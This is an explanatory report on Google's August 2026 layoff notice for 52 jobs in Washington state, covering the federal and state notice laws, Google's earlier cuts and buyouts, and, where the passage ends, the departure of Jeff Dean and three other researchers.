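# Google's August 2026 job cuts in Washington state

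## What did Google cut in Washington state, and where?

On 5 August 2026, Google notified Washington state that it was laying off 52 people there. Of these, 49 worked in Kirkland, Redmond or Seattle, and three worked remotely. Software engineers were the largest group, and the rest included managers, designers and recruiters. Google gave no reason. The cut was small for a company of Google's size, but it came in the same week that Google lost Jeff Dean and three other well-known AI researchers.

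Almost everything publicly known about the cut comes from Google's August WARN notice, a written warning of a large layoff that an employer must give in advance to workers and the government. The notice is named after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, though Washington has also had its own notice law since July 2025. According to the Washington State Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*, the employer emails the department a copy of its letter, and the department posts a downloadable version without employee information. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, was the first to report Google's filing, on the day the state released it.

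### Google's offices in the state

Google says it opened a small office in 2004 in Kirkland, a city across the lake from Seattle, and moved to a three-building campus there in 2009. It added a fourth building in 2015 and later a second campus, Kirkland Urban. In Seattle, it started with a sales office in 2006. It expanded more substantially in the autumn of 2019, opening offices in South Lake Union, a neighbourhood just north of downtown, for Google Cloud (the business that rents out computing power and software) and several other product teams. GeekWire describes Washington state as one of Google's largest engineering hubs outside its Bay Area headquarters, and says staff there work on products including Android, Chrome, Cloud, Maps and Ads.

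The number of people who work in those offices today is harder to determine. The latest dated figure is from 2022, when GeekWire reported, citing an economic analysis by Google, that the company had more than 7,200 full-time workers in the state. Google had put the number at 6,300 a year earlier, and it had a little over 4,500 in the Seattle area just before the pandemic. The Columbian, a newspaper in southern Washington, still used the 7,200 figure in January 2023, when it reported on the 12,000 layoffs that Google's parent company had just announced worldwide. A Google spokesperson declined to tell the paper how many of those layoffs would be in Washington, so the figure predates a cut of unknown size. Google's web page about its work in Washington now gives totals for volunteer hours and charitable giving, but not for employees.

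The old Washington figure may be out of date, because Google's US workforce has shrunk. PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts Google's US staff at 114,000 at the end of 2022 and just over 100,000 at the end of 2025, a fall of about 12%. If Washington had shrunk at the same rate, roughly 6,300 people would remain there. This is only a rough estimate, since Google may have cut its engineering hubs more or less than its other offices.

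### Seven buildings and three remote workers

Sutich's story for a Seattle television station, *Google lays off 52 employees across several WA locations*, is the fullest account of the August notice. It lists the street addresses and a count for each city.

| Place | Buildings | Jobs cut |
|---|---|---|
| Kirkland | 425 Urban Plaza; 451 7th Avenue S.; 747 6th Street S. | about 21 |
| Redmond | 17275 N.E. 67th Court | about 8 |
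| Seattle | 620 Boren Avenue; 1000 Mercer Street; 520 Westlake Avenue | about 20 |
| Remote, within Washington | – | 3 |

Sutich hedges most of these counts with "roughly" or "about", but they add up to exactly 52, so they are probably exact or very close.

About four-fifths of the job cuts were in Kirkland and Seattle, split almost evenly between them. This is roughly as expected, since most of Google's Washington staff worked in those two cities when the company last gave a figure. The list does not include Bellevue, where The Columbian reported a Google office in 2023. Without a headcount for each building, people outside Google can't tell whether any site lost more than its share.

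Google does not seem to have been closing an office. The state classifies each notice as a layoff or a closure, and LayoffTracker, a website that republishes these records, lists Google's as a layoff. The 49 office jobs were also spread over seven buildings, an average of seven per building, which is consistent with a layoff.

It is hard to tell from the addresses which teams lost people. All three Seattle buildings are in South Lake Union, where Google houses Cloud and several other product groups. GeekWire noted that Business Insider had reported layoffs in Google Cloud earlier in the summer, without giving a number, but GeekWire did not connect those layoffs to the 52 job cuts.

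### The job titles

The Washington State Employment Security Department's published table lists the employer, location, start date and number of workers, but not job titles. The public record of those comes from reporters' descriptions of Google's letter. GeekWire listed software engineers, engineering managers, product managers, mechatronics engineers, UX designers and recruiters. Neither GeekWire nor any later coverage said how many workers held each title. Sutich wrote that software engineers made up "the bulk" of the layoffs. Strictly, that would mean at least 27 of the 52, but it may only mean that they were the largest group.

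An engineering manager runs a team of engineers. A product manager decides what a product should do and which features the team should build first. A user experience (UX) designer works out how a product looks and behaves for its users, including the layout of a screen or the number of steps it takes to change a password.

"Mechatronics engineer" is an unusual job title at a company best known for software. Mechatronics combines mechanical engineering, electronics and control software, typically to build robots or automated production lines. Google's *Mechatronics Engineer, Data Center Automation, Controls* (2025), posted in June, advertised a job in Redmond designing automation and robotics equipment for the company's data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run its services. Base pay was $126,000 to $181,000. Applicants needed three years' experience writing control code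 for machinery such as conveyor systems, six-axis robots (jointed arms like those in car factories) and programmable logic controllers, the small, rugged computers that run factory equipment.

Google (2025) advertised the same job again in late August, this time requiring the engineer to work on site with equipment in a simulated data centre. Another advert from around that time, Google's *Robotics Automation Lead, Platforms Infrastructure*, was for a senior engineer on a Redmond team working to bring robots into data centre operations. Both jobs were in the part of Google that builds the hardware and software infrastructure for all its services.

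It is unclear whether Google cut its data centre robotics team. In 2025 it was hiring people in Redmond to build robots for data centres, and its August 2026 layoffs in Washington included mechatronics engineers and eight people in Redmond. But none of the job adverts includes a street address, so the robotics work may not have been at 17275 N.E. 67th Court, and none of the reporting on the layoff notice matched job titles to buildings. The eight in Redmond could be mechatronics engineers, or software engineers working on something else.

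### Dates and terms

Sutich reported that the workers in Kirkland learned of their layoffs between 8 July and 4 August, so some had known for four weeks when the cut became public. All eight in Redmond learned on 4 August, the day before Google filed with the state.

The separation dates, when employment ends, ran from 6 September to 4 October. The Redmond workers' date was 4 October, 61 days after they were notified. The first separation date in the state was 60 days after the first notification, which suggests that Google gave everyone about two months' notice, though the coverage does not match dates to individual people. Employees were to receive their usual pay and benefits until their separation date.

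The Next Web's *Google is cutting 52 jobs in Washington* highlights two statements about the cuts from Google's letter. The first is that the layoffs are permanent. Employers in Washington also file notices for temporary layoffs, such as one from October 2026 that the Washington State Employment Security Department lists for 220 workers at an orchard company.

Google also stated that the cuts did not result from relocating work or contracting it out of the state. It did not give the reason for them in the notice. Possible reasons include a cancelled project, a reorganisation, a wish to save money and work that software can now do.

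Google does not appear to have explained the cuts afterwards either. GeekWire asked the company for comment on the day of the filing and promised to update its story if it replied, but the story contains no reply. KIRO 7's *Google layoffs 52 people in Kirkland, Redmond, and Seattle* (2026), published on 7 September, just after the first separation date, repeated the facts of the notice and included no comment from Google. The company may have explained the cuts to the people it laid off.

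Coverage of the notice has no more detail on teams and products than the notice itself. The notice lists common job titles at seven addresses, which makes it hard to support The Next Web's claim that the filing "signals where the company no longer wants headcount". Google employs software engineers on practically everything it makes, so cutting some of them in Kirkland does not show which work it wanted less of.

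### How large the cut was

The 52 jobs amount to about 0.7% of Google's 2022 Washington workforce of 7,200. That headcount is old, but a smaller workforce would change the share only slightly. It would be 0.8% if the workforce had since fallen to 6,300, in line with the national decline, and just over 1% if it had fallen to 5,000.

The 52 layoffs in Washington amount to about one in 1,900 of Google's full-time U.S. employees, who numbered more than 100,000 at the end of 2025. They equal about 0.03% of its worldwide workforce, based on a late 2022 figure of nearly 187,000 that The Columbian took from regulatory filings.

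The 52 is a count of planned layoffs, so the number of people who actually lost their jobs may be lower. *Seattle's smaller tech layoffs are adding up* (Clarridge, 2026) included Google's cut in a review of the year's state filings. It cited a caution from Anneliese Vance-Sherman, Washington's chief labour economist, that workers who receive notice can sometimes find other positions, so not every job in a filing ends up lost. Some of the 52 may have found another post inside Google during their two months. KIRO 7 wrote in September that Google had "laid off 52 people", but it took the number from the August notice, so its report doesn't show how many actually left.

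## Why did a cut of 52 jobs have to be made public?

Google probably had to report the cut under a year-old Washington law that applies when an employer lays off 50 or more people within 30 days. Google was laying off 52. The older federal WARN Act almost certainly did not apply, because it counts layoffs at each workplace separately and no Google site in Washington was losing anywhere near 50 people. There is some doubt about whether the state law applied, because the agency that runs it describes the test differently from the statute.

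### The federal test

The federal *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* of 1988 requires certain employers to give 60 days' written notice before a plant closing or a mass layoff. They must notify the workers or their union, the state and the local government. The law covers businesses with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers. It also covers businesses with at least 100 employees, including part-timers, who together work at least 4,000 hours a week.

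Under the Act, a mass layoff occurs when an employer cuts, within 30 days, at least 500 people at a single site of employment, or at least 50 people who make up at least 33% of the site's staff. Part-timers don't count towards any of these figures.

The percentage requirement makes the federal threshold hard to reach at a large office. A site with 150 staff reaches it at 50 layoffs, but a site with 600 staff needs 198 and a site with 2,000 needs 500. Google employed more than 7,200 people in the state in 2022, mostly in Kirkland and Seattle. It could probably have cut a few hundred people at one of its bigger campuses without having to give notice under federal law.

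Google's actual cuts were far smaller. Sutich reported about 21 in Kirkland, 20 in Seattle and eight in Redmond. Neighbouring buildings can count as one site, but even if all three Kirkland addresses were combined and the three remote workers were added, the total would be 24. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, a primer written for Congress, says the federal test does not combine job losses at different sites, so Google did not have to add Kirkland and Seattle together.

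The Act combines separate rounds of layoffs at the same site if they fall within 90 days, unless the employer can show they had separate causes. Google would have needed about 29 more layoffs in Kirkland in that period to reach 50, and those 50 people would also have had to make up at least a third of the site's workforce.

### Washington's test

Washington's legislature passed its own notice law, Senate Bill 5525, in 2025. The final votes were 59 to 38 in the House and 29 to 19 in the Senate, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 5525* (2025). Governor Bob Ferguson signed the bill on 13 May, and it took effect on 27 July.

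The law covers any employer with 50 or more employees in the state, excluding part-timers. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Senate Bill 6106* (2026), which amended the law, gives the current definition of a mass layoff as a cut, other than a closure, that causes job losses "during any 30-day period of 50 or more employees, excluding part-time employees". The definition sets no percentage and doesn't mention a site.

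| | Federal WARN Act | State notice law |
|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | 100 or more employees | 50 or more employees in Washington |
| Size of a mass layoff | 50 or more people who are at least 33% of staff, or 500 or more people | 50 or more people |
| Where the losses must fall | One site | Anywhere in the state, on the statute's wording |
| Period | 30 days, or 90 days for separate rounds at one site | 30 days |
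| Google's figure | About 21 in the worst-hit city | 52 |
| Does Google's cut meet the test? | No | Yes, on the statute's wording |

Google's 52 cuts exceeded the state threshold of 50 by only two, and part-time employees don't count toward that threshold. The state defines part-time employees as those who average fewer than 20 hours a week or who have worked for the employer for fewer than six of the previous 12 months. A full-time engineer who joined Google in April 2026 would therefore count as part-time. If three of the 52 were recent hires like this, the total would fall to 49 and the law would not have required a notice. The coverage doesn't include anyone's start date.

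The law also bars employers from including anyone who is on paid family or medical leave in a mass layoff. The notice requirement has exceptions, mainly for natural disasters, sudden events outside the employer's control, some construction projects and companies trying to raise money to avoid the layoff. None of these exceptions appears to apply to Google.

If Google had made the same cut in the summer of 2024, it probably would not have had to tell the state. This affects any comparison with its earlier layoffs.

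### The agency's version

The Washington State Employment Security Department's guidance page for employers describes a mass layoff as the loss of 50 or more full-time workers in 30 days "at a single site of employment". The statute's definition doesn't require the losses to be at a single site. Under the department's description, Google's 52 layoffs would have fallen short of the state test as well as the federal one.

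Three law firms follow the statute's text. Seyfarth's *Workforce Reductions in Washington* (2026) notes that the law does not limit a mass layoff to one site, so "layoffs across multiple sites may be aggregated". Perkins Coie's *Washington State Enacts New Notice Requirements for Business Closures and Mass Layoffs* (2025) calls the single-site language "noticeably absent". Jackson Lewis' *Washington State Joins the Mini-WARN Act Club* warns employers that some cuts will trigger the state law but not the federal one. These firms advise employers, so they have some reason to err on the side of caution, but the text supports their reading.

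The omission does not look like a mistake either. The statute defines "single site of employment" but uses the phrase only in its definition of a business closing. The first draft, the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5525* (2025), which senators introduced that January, did the same. Legislators left both definitions unchanged when they amended the law in March 2026 through a bill the Employment Security Department had requested.

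The department may have kept wording from the federal law. Its sentence about reduced hours is almost identical to one in the Washington State Legislature's summary of the federal Act. On its guidance page, the department also tells employers to notify the community's chief elected official, which federal law requires but state law does not.

The Washington State Employment Security Department could clear this up with a formal rule. Its *Protecting workers facing unemployment due to businesses closing or mass layoffs* lists three phases of rule-making under the new law, and none deals with the definition of a mass layoff. The most recent phase covers which documents an employer needs to claim an exception, and the department scheduled a hearing on it for 10 June 2026.

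A guidance page can't override a statute, so the statewide reading is probably correct. But an employer reading only the guidance could reasonably conclude the opposite.

### Why an unsure employer would file anyway

Under the state law, an employer that fails to give the required notice owes each worker back pay and lost benefits for every day of the violation, up to 60 days. Any wages it paid during that time reduce the amount. It also faces a fine of up to $500 a day for not notifying the Employment Security Department, though it can avoid the fine by paying the workers what it owes within three weeks.

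The fine is trivial for a large company, at $30,000 for 60 days. Back pay could cost much more. If an employer laid off 52 people earning $150,000 a year without notice, 60 days' pay would come to about $1.3 million, before benefits.

The federal penalties are similar, with the same 60-day limit on back pay. But federal law also caps back pay at half the number of days the person worked for the employer, so someone who had been there for 40 days could claim at most 20 days' pay. The state bill report mentions no such cap. Workers, their union or the Washington State Employment Security Department can sue under the state law within three years, although the department says it would do so only rarely, against employers that repeatedly break the law. A court can reduce the penalty for an employer that acted in good faith after a reasonable investigation, but it can't stop the layoff.

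The department tells employers, "If in doubt, report the layoff," and adds that there is no penalty for reporting one when the law doesn't require it. Federal policy is similar. Under the WARN Act, employers below the thresholds should still give notice where possible, and the US Department of Labor calls notice in ambiguous cases "civically desirable", according to a legal guide on JD Supra, a website that publishes articles by law firms.

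Some employers seem to file notices when they don't have to. In October 2026 the Washington State Employment Security Department received one from Jack in the Box, a fast-food chain, about a closure in Kent affecting 15 people. Starbucks filed one the same week for closures affecting 51 people in Seattle, Redmond, Vancouver and Spokane. Even for closures, the statute requires notice only if at least 50 people lose their jobs at one site. With 51 people spread over four cities, no city can have had more than 48.

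Amazon's cuts that August are a closer parallel to Google's. The largest group was 49 people in one Bellevue building, one short of the threshold, according to *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs* (Schlosser, 2026). KIRO 7's *Amazon laying off 121 Washington employees in Seattle, Bellevue, and Sumner* (2026) gave a total of 12 sites, so the rest were spread over 11 others. Amazon may have filed because it added up its layoffs across the state, as the statute's wording suggests, because it treated neighbouring buildings as a single campus, or just to be safe.

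### What the dates suggest

Google began telling people about the layoffs on 8 July and filed the August notice four weeks later, on 5 August. According to Sutich, the separation dates ran from 6 September to 4 October.

The state law's 30-day period applies to the job losses, so it is measured by the separation dates. There are 28 days between the first and the last, so all 52 fall just inside one 30-day window. A window that opened on 6 September would have closed on 5 October.

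An employer also has to wait 60 days after giving notice before carrying out a mass layoff. The last separation date was exactly 60 days after Google's filing, but the first, 6 September, was 32 days after it. The people who left on that first date had probably received their own 60 days' notice, counted from 8 July.

One explanation is that Google laid people off in smaller groups that eventually added up to more than 50. The total is 52 with the eight people in Redmond, but 44 without them, which is too few to require a notice. Google told the Redmond workers on 4 August and filed the next day, as one would expect if those layoffs had taken it over the threshold. If this explanation is right, Google had no mass layoff to report in July.

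This is an inference from incomplete evidence. Sutich gives no notification dates for the 20 people in Seattle or the three remote workers. Some of the Kirkland group may also have been notified on 4 August, in which case the running total before that day was lower than 44. It is also unclear whether Google saw the cuts as separate decisions or as one plan carried out in stages.

The other explanation is caution. Google's lawyers would have seen that the statewide total was close to 50 and that the statute seems to count statewide totals, although the guidance page doesn't. Filing would have been the easy choice whether or not they thought the law required it, so the notice may not reflect any firm view at Google about what the law means. The timing fits the first explanation slightly better, because a company acting purely out of caution could have filed in July. But both explanations could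 be true, since Google may have begun to worry about the law only when the total approached 50.

The 32-day gap is not evidence that Google broke the law. Perkins Coie notes that the state law has no equivalent of the federal 90-day rule for combining rounds of layoffs, and the statute does not specify what an employer should do when a later round brings an earlier one over the threshold. If the department's single-site reading is right, Google didn't owe anyone a notice under the state law.

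### What Google had to disclose

The state law sets out what goes into a notice. The employer must give:

- the name and address of each site affected, and a company contact
- whether the cut is permanent or temporary
- the date of the first job loss and the expected schedule for the rest
- the job titles affected
- whether the cut results from, or will result in, moving the work elsewhere or contracting it out
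- the names and addresses of the workers, which go only to the Employment Security Department and to any union that represents them.

Much of what the public knows about Google's cut is information required by this list, including the two statements that The Next Web highlighted, on whether the cuts were permanent and on relocation or contracting out. Any notice under the state law has to address both points, so it is hard to infer much from Google's mentioning them.

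A legislative committee added the question about contracting out to the first draft of the bill. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5525* (2025) records that supporters at the committee hearing wanted employers to disclose whether they had outsourced the work, as evidence of job displacement. Only two people testified: the bill's sponsor, Senator Annette Cleveland, and a representative of SPEEA, a union for aerospace engineers. The committee also dropped a proposal that would have made employers pay for up to 120 days of health insurance after a layoff.

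The list doesn't include reasons for the cut other than relocation and outsourcing, so it is not unusual that Google didn't give its reasons in this kind of document.

The rules on names changed five months before Google filed. Under the original 2025 law, an employer had to name everyone losing a job in the notice sent to each affected worker. Jackson Lewis pointed out at the time that laid-off colleagues would therefore all receive one another's names and separation dates. The notice to the department also included home addresses.

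Legislators removed the names from workers' notices in March 2026. The amendment passed the Senate 48 to 0 and the House 75 to 18, and it took effect on 17 March, the day the governor signed it. It also exempted the names and addresses held by the Washington State Employment Security Department from public records requests. Under a rule adopted in February and set out in its *WSR 26-06-021* (2026), the department can still use workers' details to help them get unemployment benefits and other support.

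The public can still see details such as job titles in the downloadable notice, according to the Washington State Employment Security Department's *Gov. Ferguson signs updated mass layoff notice requirements into law*. Anyone can sign up for an email when a new notice appears, so news of a filing can spread quickly. But without names, outsiders can't contact the 52 people to find out which teams they were on or how many found another job at Google.

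### What notices leave out

WARN notices are useful because employers must file them whether or not they want publicity, but they are a poor measure of how many jobs a company is cutting.

The most obvious gap is cuts of fewer than 50 people. If Google had cut only 44 jobs, the state law would not have required a notice, and there might have been no news story. An employer could also lay off 49 people every 31 days, a total of 588 in a year, without ever reaching 50 in a 30-day period. The federal rule on combining rounds would help only if enough of them worked at the same site. There is no evidence that Google has done this, but because it is possible, the absence of a notice proves little about how many jobs an employer has cut.

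Contractors are missing too, because the law counts only a company's own employees. Many people who work on Google's products are employed by other companies, which would normally give any notice if those workers lost their jobs. Fortune's *Union accuses Google of retaliating against workers for organizing* (2023) describes one such case, in which the Alphabet Workers Union alleged that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had illegally ended the contract employment of most of a 118-person group that produced Google's help pages and was trying to unionise. More than 70% of the group, or at least 83 people, had learned that they would lose their jobs, compared with 52 in the August notice.

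Both laws also exclude voluntary departures and retirements, so a company can shrink through a voluntary exit programme without filing a notice. Jobs left empty after someone quits don't count either. A separate Washington law now lets some people who volunteer for a layoff claim unemployment benefits, but it did not change who counts under the notice law.

Notices can also make layoffs look more numerous than they are. Some of the people listed may find another job in the company, and a new filing does not always mean a new round of cuts. *Filing* (Bishop, 2026) describes an Amazon notice from November covering about 95 jobs in Washington. Amazon confirmed that these cuts were part of layoffs it had already announced in its retail business, so adding the 95 to the announced total would have counted them twice.

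The August notice may cover only a small part of Google's 2026 job cuts. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, cited TechCrunch reporting that the company had let go of between 1,500 and 3,000 engineers that year. Even if all 52 people in Washington were engineers, they would be about 2% to 3% of that total. The notice isn't enough to confirm or rule out the larger figure, because it covers one state and a few weeks of separations.

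## Was it Google's largest cut in the state since 2023?

It may have been, but public records can't confirm it. The August notice is the only one Google is known to have filed in Washington, so the 52 jobs are the largest cut the company has disclosed there. Google also made several rounds of layoffs between 2023 and 2026 without saying how many jobs it cut in Washington. For most of that time, it could have cut a few hundred jobs in the state without having to file a notice.

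### Three versions of the claim

The claim began with GeekWire, which called the August cut Google's "first significant reduction in the state since 2023". The Next Web repeated this the same day. Three days later, IBTimes UK's *Google Lays Off 52 Employees in Washington, Including Engineers, Managers, and Recruiters* (2026) went further in its summary, which calls the cut Google's largest layoff in the state since 2023. The article itself says only that the cut "appears to be its largest publicly disclosed round".

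The August 2026 cut was Google's largest "publicly disclosed" cut in Washington since 2023 as long as no bigger one is on the public record. Without "publicly disclosed," the claim would also be false if Google had made a bigger cut that was never disclosed.

GeekWire's version is in some ways the hardest to satisfy, though it sounds the mildest. If this was the first significant cut since 2023, every cut in between was smaller, so it was also the largest. The wording also rules out, say, a cut of 45 people in 2024, which "largest" would allow. A "reduction" could include people who accepted severance pay to leave, while a "layoff" does not. But GeekWire doesn't say how many jobs count as significant, so its claim is difficult to disprove.

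### January 2023

On 20 January 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced 12,000 layoffs worldwide, about 6% of its staff. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company had "hired for a different economic reality" during the pandemic. The layoffs included workers in Washington. *Google lays off 12,000 globally, impact on Seattle area workers unclear* (Geraldo, 2023), a Seattle Times story republished by The Columbian, noted that Seattle-area employees were posting on social media about losing their jobs. On the same day, the city of Kirkland announced that Google had dropped plans for four new buildings with room for up to 6,000 workers.

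Google never published the number of Washington employees it laid off in 2023. If it cut its 7,200 employees in the state at the same rate as the rest of the company, about 430 to 460 of them lost their jobs, roughly nine times as many as in August 2026. The true number could be quite different, because Google may have cut some offices and teams much more than others.

Google does not seem to have filed a layoff notice in Washington in January 2023. WARN Firehose's *Washington Layoffs* (2023), compiled from state records, lists six notices for that month, covering 3,486 workers, including notices from Amazon and Microsoft but none from Google. WARN Firehose's *Google Layoffs & WARN Notices*, which predates the August notice, shows Google filings only in Arizona, California, Michigan and Ohio. WARNTracker's *Google Layoffs*, which lists Google notices from 2012 to July 2025, has no Washington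 location either.

Both websites have flaws. WARN Firehose leaves out New York, where WARNTracker lists notices covering 887 people in 2023 and 225 in 2024. WARNTracker's total appears to count the 887 three times, and one of its entries says only "2 locations". But WARN Firehose does collect notices from Washington, and it is unlikely that both sites missed one from a company as prominent as Google.

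Google did file notices in California on the day of the announcement, covering 857 people at 12 locations, according to WARNTracker. California and New York already had their own notice laws, but Washington didn't, so only the federal WARN Act applied there. The Act's threshold is a third of a site's staff, so Google could have laid off 460 people at one Washington campus of about 1,400 or more without giving notice.

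If Google could cut more than 400 jobs in the state without filing a notice, the absence of notices in the following two years is very weak evidence of whether it cut 60 or 100. The site WARNTracker found only 3,442 of the 12,000 layoffs, or 29%, in the notice records of California, Washington and New York combined. The rest were abroad, in other states or in cuts that did not require a notice.

### The cuts of 2024 and early 2025

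In January 2024, Google laid off hundreds of people in its hardware, voice assistant and engineering teams. TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026) places cuts to the same three groups in January 2026, probably by mistake. WARNTracker lists a notice for 383 people that took effect on 10 March 2024, exactly 60 days after 10 January, and the New York notice for 225 people took effect three weeks later. California's records for January 2026 show only 77 Google layoffs.

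This round is the most likely to have cut more than 52 jobs in Washington. The state had about 6% of Google's US staff at the end of 2022, so an evenly spread US cut of about 830 jobs would have included 52 there. The two notices cover 608 people and exclude employees at sites where Google didn't have to file. Washington was also Google's second-largest engineering centre after the Bay Area, according to Geraldo, and this round affected engineers. But no Washington figure is available, and the number could be anywhere from a handful to more than 100.

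Google made smaller cuts through the rest of 2024. *Google Layoffs* (2026), from WARNact, another site that tracks notices, mentions cuts in the division that handles Android, Chrome and Pixel phones, followed by about 200 more job cuts in early 2025. Some Washington staff work on Android and Chrome, so these cuts may have affected the state. Google also filed notices in California for 105 people whose jobs ended between April and July 2025.

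### After Washington's law took effect

Layoff records are better from 27 July 2025, when the state's layoff notice law took effect. Google does not appear to have filed a notice in Washington from then until August 2026. If it followed the wording of the statute, it made no other cut in the state as large as the August one during those 12 months. But the Employment Security Department's guidance counts each site separately, so if Google relied on that instead, it could have made a larger cut without filing.

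Google did cut jobs in California in that period. It filed nine notices there in September 2025, covering 50 people in Sunnyvale, a city near its headquarters. On 26 January 2026 it filed seven more, covering 77 jobs at seven buildings, all in Sunnyvale according to California EDD, the state's employment department. Three of the buildings accounted for 70 of those jobs, and the other four lost between one and three each. The state's records show no other Google notice from mid-December 2025 to 20 May 2026.

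LayoffTracker's *Google layoffs in 2026* (2026), updated after the August notice, lists the same seven California notices and the one in Washington, totaling 129 jobs. The August notice covers more people than any other on the list. But Google filed the seven California notices together, and combined they cover more people.

Google Cloud also had layoffs in late May and early June 2026, for which LayoffTracker shows no notice in any state. Kanchwala's *Google Is Quietly Laying Off Employees From Its Cloud Division* reported that they took place over about two weeks. They affected the Threat Intelligence Group, which researches criminal and state-backed hackers, Mandiant, a cybersecurity company that Google bought in 2022, and other Cloud teams. Google didn't say how many people it laid off.

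Both accounts of Google's reason come from Business Insider's reporting, but they differ slightly. Chowdhury (2026) wrote in *Google cuts Cloud jobs while expanding AI investments* that in at least some cases Google cited a need to move resources to faster-growing parts of the business. Kanchwala wrote that Google did so in at least one case, and that the growth areas included AI in particular. Google said publicly only that it regularly reviews its internal structures to meet the needs of customers and the industry.

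News reports don't include the locations of the laid-off Cloud workers. Google has Cloud teams in Seattle, so some may have been in Washington. The layoffs made national news but led to no known notice anywhere, even in California. Washington's notice law was already in force, so the number laid off there was probably below 50 in any 30-day period.

The table lists Google's known cuts since the start of 2024. For cuts known from notices, the dates are when the jobs ended. Some rows may overlap, because a notice can cover part of a round that the press reported separately.

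| Date | Part of Google | Jobs cut | Washington staff affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Hardware, voice assistant, engineering | Hundreds | Unknown |
| Rest of 2024 | Android, Chrome, Pixel and other operations | Unknown | Unknown |
| Early 2025 | Unknown | About 200 | Unknown |
| April to July 2025 | California offices | 105 | No |
| 2025 | Cloud, mainly user experience teams | Unknown | Unknown |
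| November 2025 | Sunnyvale offices | 50 | No |
| March to April 2026 | Sunnyvale offices | 77 | No |
| May to June 2026 | Cloud, including Mandiant | Unknown | Unknown, but probably fewer than 50 |
| September to October 2026 | Seven Washington offices and remote staff | 52 | Yes, all 52 |

The table leaves out a reorganisation in the summer of 2025, when Google eliminated more than a third of its managers of small teams, according to TechSpot. It is unclear how many left the company and how many moved to other jobs there.

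### Paying people to leave

Google has also been shrinking some teams through voluntary exit programmes, which offer severance pay to employees who choose to leave. It made the first offers in 2025 to parts of its US business. More teams followed, including its global business organisation in February 2026. Google has also made offers in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland since June 2026, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had already run the scheme in the UK.

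The best-documented terms are from Switzerland, where Google has about 5,000 staff. People who left received one month's pay for each year they had worked at the company, up to a year's salary. Google announced the offer in mid-June and answered applicants by mid-July, and the first people left in August. The scheme excluded Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. Earlier rounds had also excluded Google Cloud.

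The total number of people who have accepted is unknown. Reuters couldn't establish it, and reported only that at least four people had signed up in one Swiss team of about 50. The Alphabet Workers Union says Google has offered exit packages to more than 70,000 workers since the union's campaign for job security began. If 8% of them accepted, as in the Swiss team, about 5,600 people would have left. One team is a poor basis for an estimate, but even a much lower rate would mean far more departures than Google's 2026 layoff notices cover.

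Other figures also suggest that layoffs account for only part of the decline in staff. Google's US workforce fell by nearly 14,000 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Alphabet laid off more than 14,000 people worldwide between the start of 2023 and July 2026, according to TechSpot. Some of those people worked abroad, and Google was also hiring in the US during this time, so many of the US departures were probably resignations or voluntary exits.

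Exit packages cast doubt on GeekWire's version of the claim. If one in 100 of Google's 7,200 Washington employees had taken a package, that would be 72 people, more than the August cut. Layoff notices would not include these departures, and Google has not published how many Washington employees took packages.

A buyout offer doesn't rule out later layoffs. Reuters reported that Google had at least once cut jobs in a division after offering buyouts there. It is not known whether any of the 52 people in Washington had been offered buyouts first.

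### The petition

Some Google employees had already asked the company to make such an offer before any compulsory layoff. On 16 July 2026, nearly 100 of them gathered outside its headquarters in Mountain View, California, to deliver a petition with more than 4,500 signatures, according to the Taiwanese technology site TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). They addressed it to Pichai and three other executives.

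The petition asked for guaranteed severance pay, companywide voluntary exit offers before any layoffs, and the option to take severance as extended paid leave. TechSpot reported that the union also wanted Google to stop using performance ratings that workers say are based on quotas. Google has denied forcing managers to give each rating to a set share of staff.

A staff member in Pichai's office accepted the petition and agreed to pass it on. Parul Koul, a Google software engineer and the union's president, said the workers otherwise met mostly closed doors and silence. Google did not immediately respond to TechSpot's request for comment and does not appear to have publicly answered the demands since.

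The union credits its campaign for the spread of exit packages. Google told Reuters it had expanded the programme in June "to support our important work ahead" and did not mention the campaign. The expansion to five more countries began before the workers delivered their petition, though the campaign was already under way.

Google had begun telling workers in Kirkland about their layoffs eight days before the rally, although the cut didn't become public until August.

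### How well the claim holds up

IBTimes UK's cautious wording, "largest publicly disclosed", is correct but not very informative, because the August notice is the only known Google notice in the state. News coverage up to early November 2026 shows no sign of a later one, and KIRO 7's September story was about the August notice.

The claim that this was Google's largest layoff in Washington since 2023 is unproven. It is probably true for the period after July 2025, when the state notice law took effect. The evidence for the preceding two and a half years is much weaker, and the January 2024 round could easily have been larger. GeekWire's "first significant reduction" reasonably describes what was publicly known at the time, but it is uncertain for the same reason, and more so if voluntary exits count. Google could settle the question by publishing how many Washington jobs it cut in each round.

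## Who were the four who left the same week, and why did they go?

Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals left Google to start Discovery Loop, a company that is building AI to run scientific experiments. They say they wanted to do research in a way that Google wasn't set up for. Google's main AI laboratory also had a late flagship model and a series of departures that year, which may have made leaving easier, but there is no direct evidence that this was why any of them left. They resigned, so they are not among the 52 people in the August notice.

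### What each of them built

Dean, Google's chief scientist, joined the company in 1999 as its 30th employee, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026). In his early years there, he worked on the systems that let Google store and process very large amounts of data, often with Ghemawat. Google published papers on three of these systems between 2003 and 2006, and other companies later based much of their own data processing on the same ideas.

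The Google File System splits huge files into pieces and keeps copies of each piece on several machines, so that no data disappears when one of them breaks. MapReduce divides a calculation among thousands of computers. For example, to count how often each word appears on the web, each computer counts the words in its own batch of pages, and other computers add up the results. Bigtable is a database that can spread a single table over thousands of machines.

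Ghemawat is known more for this kind of work, called distributed computing, than for AI research. He and Dean shared a 2012 award for it from the ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, according to *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. His skills still matter to AI because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once and need software to coordinate them.

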